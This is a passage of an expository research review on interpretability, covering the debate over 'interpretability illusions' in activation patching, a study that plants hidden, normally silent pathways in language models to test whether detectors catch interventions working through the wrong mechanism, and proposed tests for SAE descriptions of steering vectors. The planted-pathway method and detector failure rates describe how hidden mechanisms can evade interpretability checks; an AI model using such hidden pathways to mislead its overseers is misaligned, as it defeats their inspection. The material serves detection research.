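*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that such cases are facts about distributed representations, not illusions, and that the check also rejects sound directions. In the three-value network, removing the null-space part of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the paper calculates that patching with this remainder keeps only 20% of the effect.

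Patching along a direction requires rescaling the remainder to length 1, which that calculation does not do. Once rescaled, the remainder transfers the full effect because it is parallel to the output weights. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then also passes the check, for the same reason. The check therefore cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this toy network, whose output is a single number, and the GPT-2 results are more informative.

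Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failure to find anything, since they found accuracies of around 85% in other work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one decision, so a consistent partial effect can matter even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

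### Detecting the wrong mechanism

Neither side could check its view against known cases, because nobody knows which successful interventions on a real model use the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 7B. Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them, and an intervention can activate it by pushing u·x higher. To label an intervention, they run it again with the planted units switched off. If it had produced the intended answer and the answer now flips, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

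They tested about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing the right verb form and choosing "he" or "she". They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a success that works through the wrong mechanism above a genuine one. Random ranking would give an AUROC of 0.5.

Distance from natural activations failed to detect successes that used the wrong mechanism. The distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Distance was also uninformative in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), where interventions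 on Gemma 3 moved the activations at two neighbouring positions about equally far but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed.

Liu and Chen's own method looks at later layers instead. It records the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and calculates

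(margin before − margin after) / typical natural margin

where the margin is how strongly the model prefers its answer. If the margin falls from 3 to 0.5 and is typically 2.5, the result is 1, which means that unusual neuron activity supplied as much of the decision as a natural prompt normally does.

When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, this method scored 0.82 to 1.00 on every model. These scores partly follow from the test's design, particularly for newly added units. Their natural range is zero, so clamping them comes close to the operation that defines the labels. The harder test spreads the pathway over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual. For this case, Liu and Chen also tried moving each layer's activity towards nearby natural examples before clamping it.

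| Model and task | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Moving, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B, pronouns | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 1.4B, verbs | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 6.9B, pronouns | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B, verbs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
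| Qwen2.5 7B, verbs | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helps in most rows, but no detector was reliable for pronouns in Qwen or GPT-2. Dense edits could well produce this kind of case, because they can combine many features that never occur together, even if each is at an ordinary strength.

How a researcher finds the vector also matters. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to produce the intended answer in a model with detectable planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways. This is a reason to be cautious about methods such as task vector cleaning, which chooses coefficients by their effect on the answer. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during training cut the share of successes that relied mostly on the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

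The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. With mean-difference vectors and other standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their range. But the same measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its range, so it provides little evidence about unusual combinations of in-range values. The method also requires a choice between two answers and clamps neurons only at the final token. Liu and Chen have not tested it on long steered texts.

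### Tests that would support a description

A useful test is one that the proposed feature list could fail even if the vector steers well. One option is to predict the vector's effect on new prompts, including some where it should be small. If the corrigibility vector works by lowering feature 14004, it should have a larger effect where that feature is active than where it is already at zero. There would be no reason to expect this difference if the vector works by raising feature 3517. A researcher could sort new prompts by the natural coefficient of 14004, write down the expected pattern and then steer. Using prompts with different topics and formats would also help expose effects that depend on context.

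Removing a feature, unlike adding it, tests whether the model ordinarily uses that feature for a behaviour. If it does, removing the feature on prompts that already produce the behaviour should weaken the behaviour. Removing a hidden pathway has no effect because the pathway is already inactive on those prompts. In the three-value network, setting h₂ to zero changes nothing, while setting h₃ to zero removes the output. A negative result is harder to interpret because another feature may take over the same job. Removing several candidates together can help rule this out.

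The description should also predict results better than rival descriptions that fit the vector equally well. To find a rival, a researcher can repeat the sparse search without the main features on the first list, or use another dictionary. The researcher can then add half the features from each list and see which list better predicts the results, much as in the rotation test of Ma and colleagues.

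Even this comparison may not distinguish the two lists. In the earlier example, features 1 and 2 add up to the same v as features 3 and 4, and each of the four directions has a component of 1/2 along v. If later layers respond only to the component along v, each feature alone produces half the effect, and both lists pass the comparison. It can distinguish them only if the model also responds to the parts of the features that cancel in the sum.

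A researcher can also decompose the same vector with SAEs that differ in random seed, size and training text. The main features should match in direction and in the texts that activate them, not only in their labels, and removing the matched features should have similar effects. A realistic test is whether the same few groups of related features account for most of the effect in every dictionary, since SAEs disagree on many features even for ordinary activations and are unlikely to agree on every entry of a 500-feature list. Random vectors of the same length provide a baseline, because some features may turn up in almost any decomposition, as Mayne and colleagues found.
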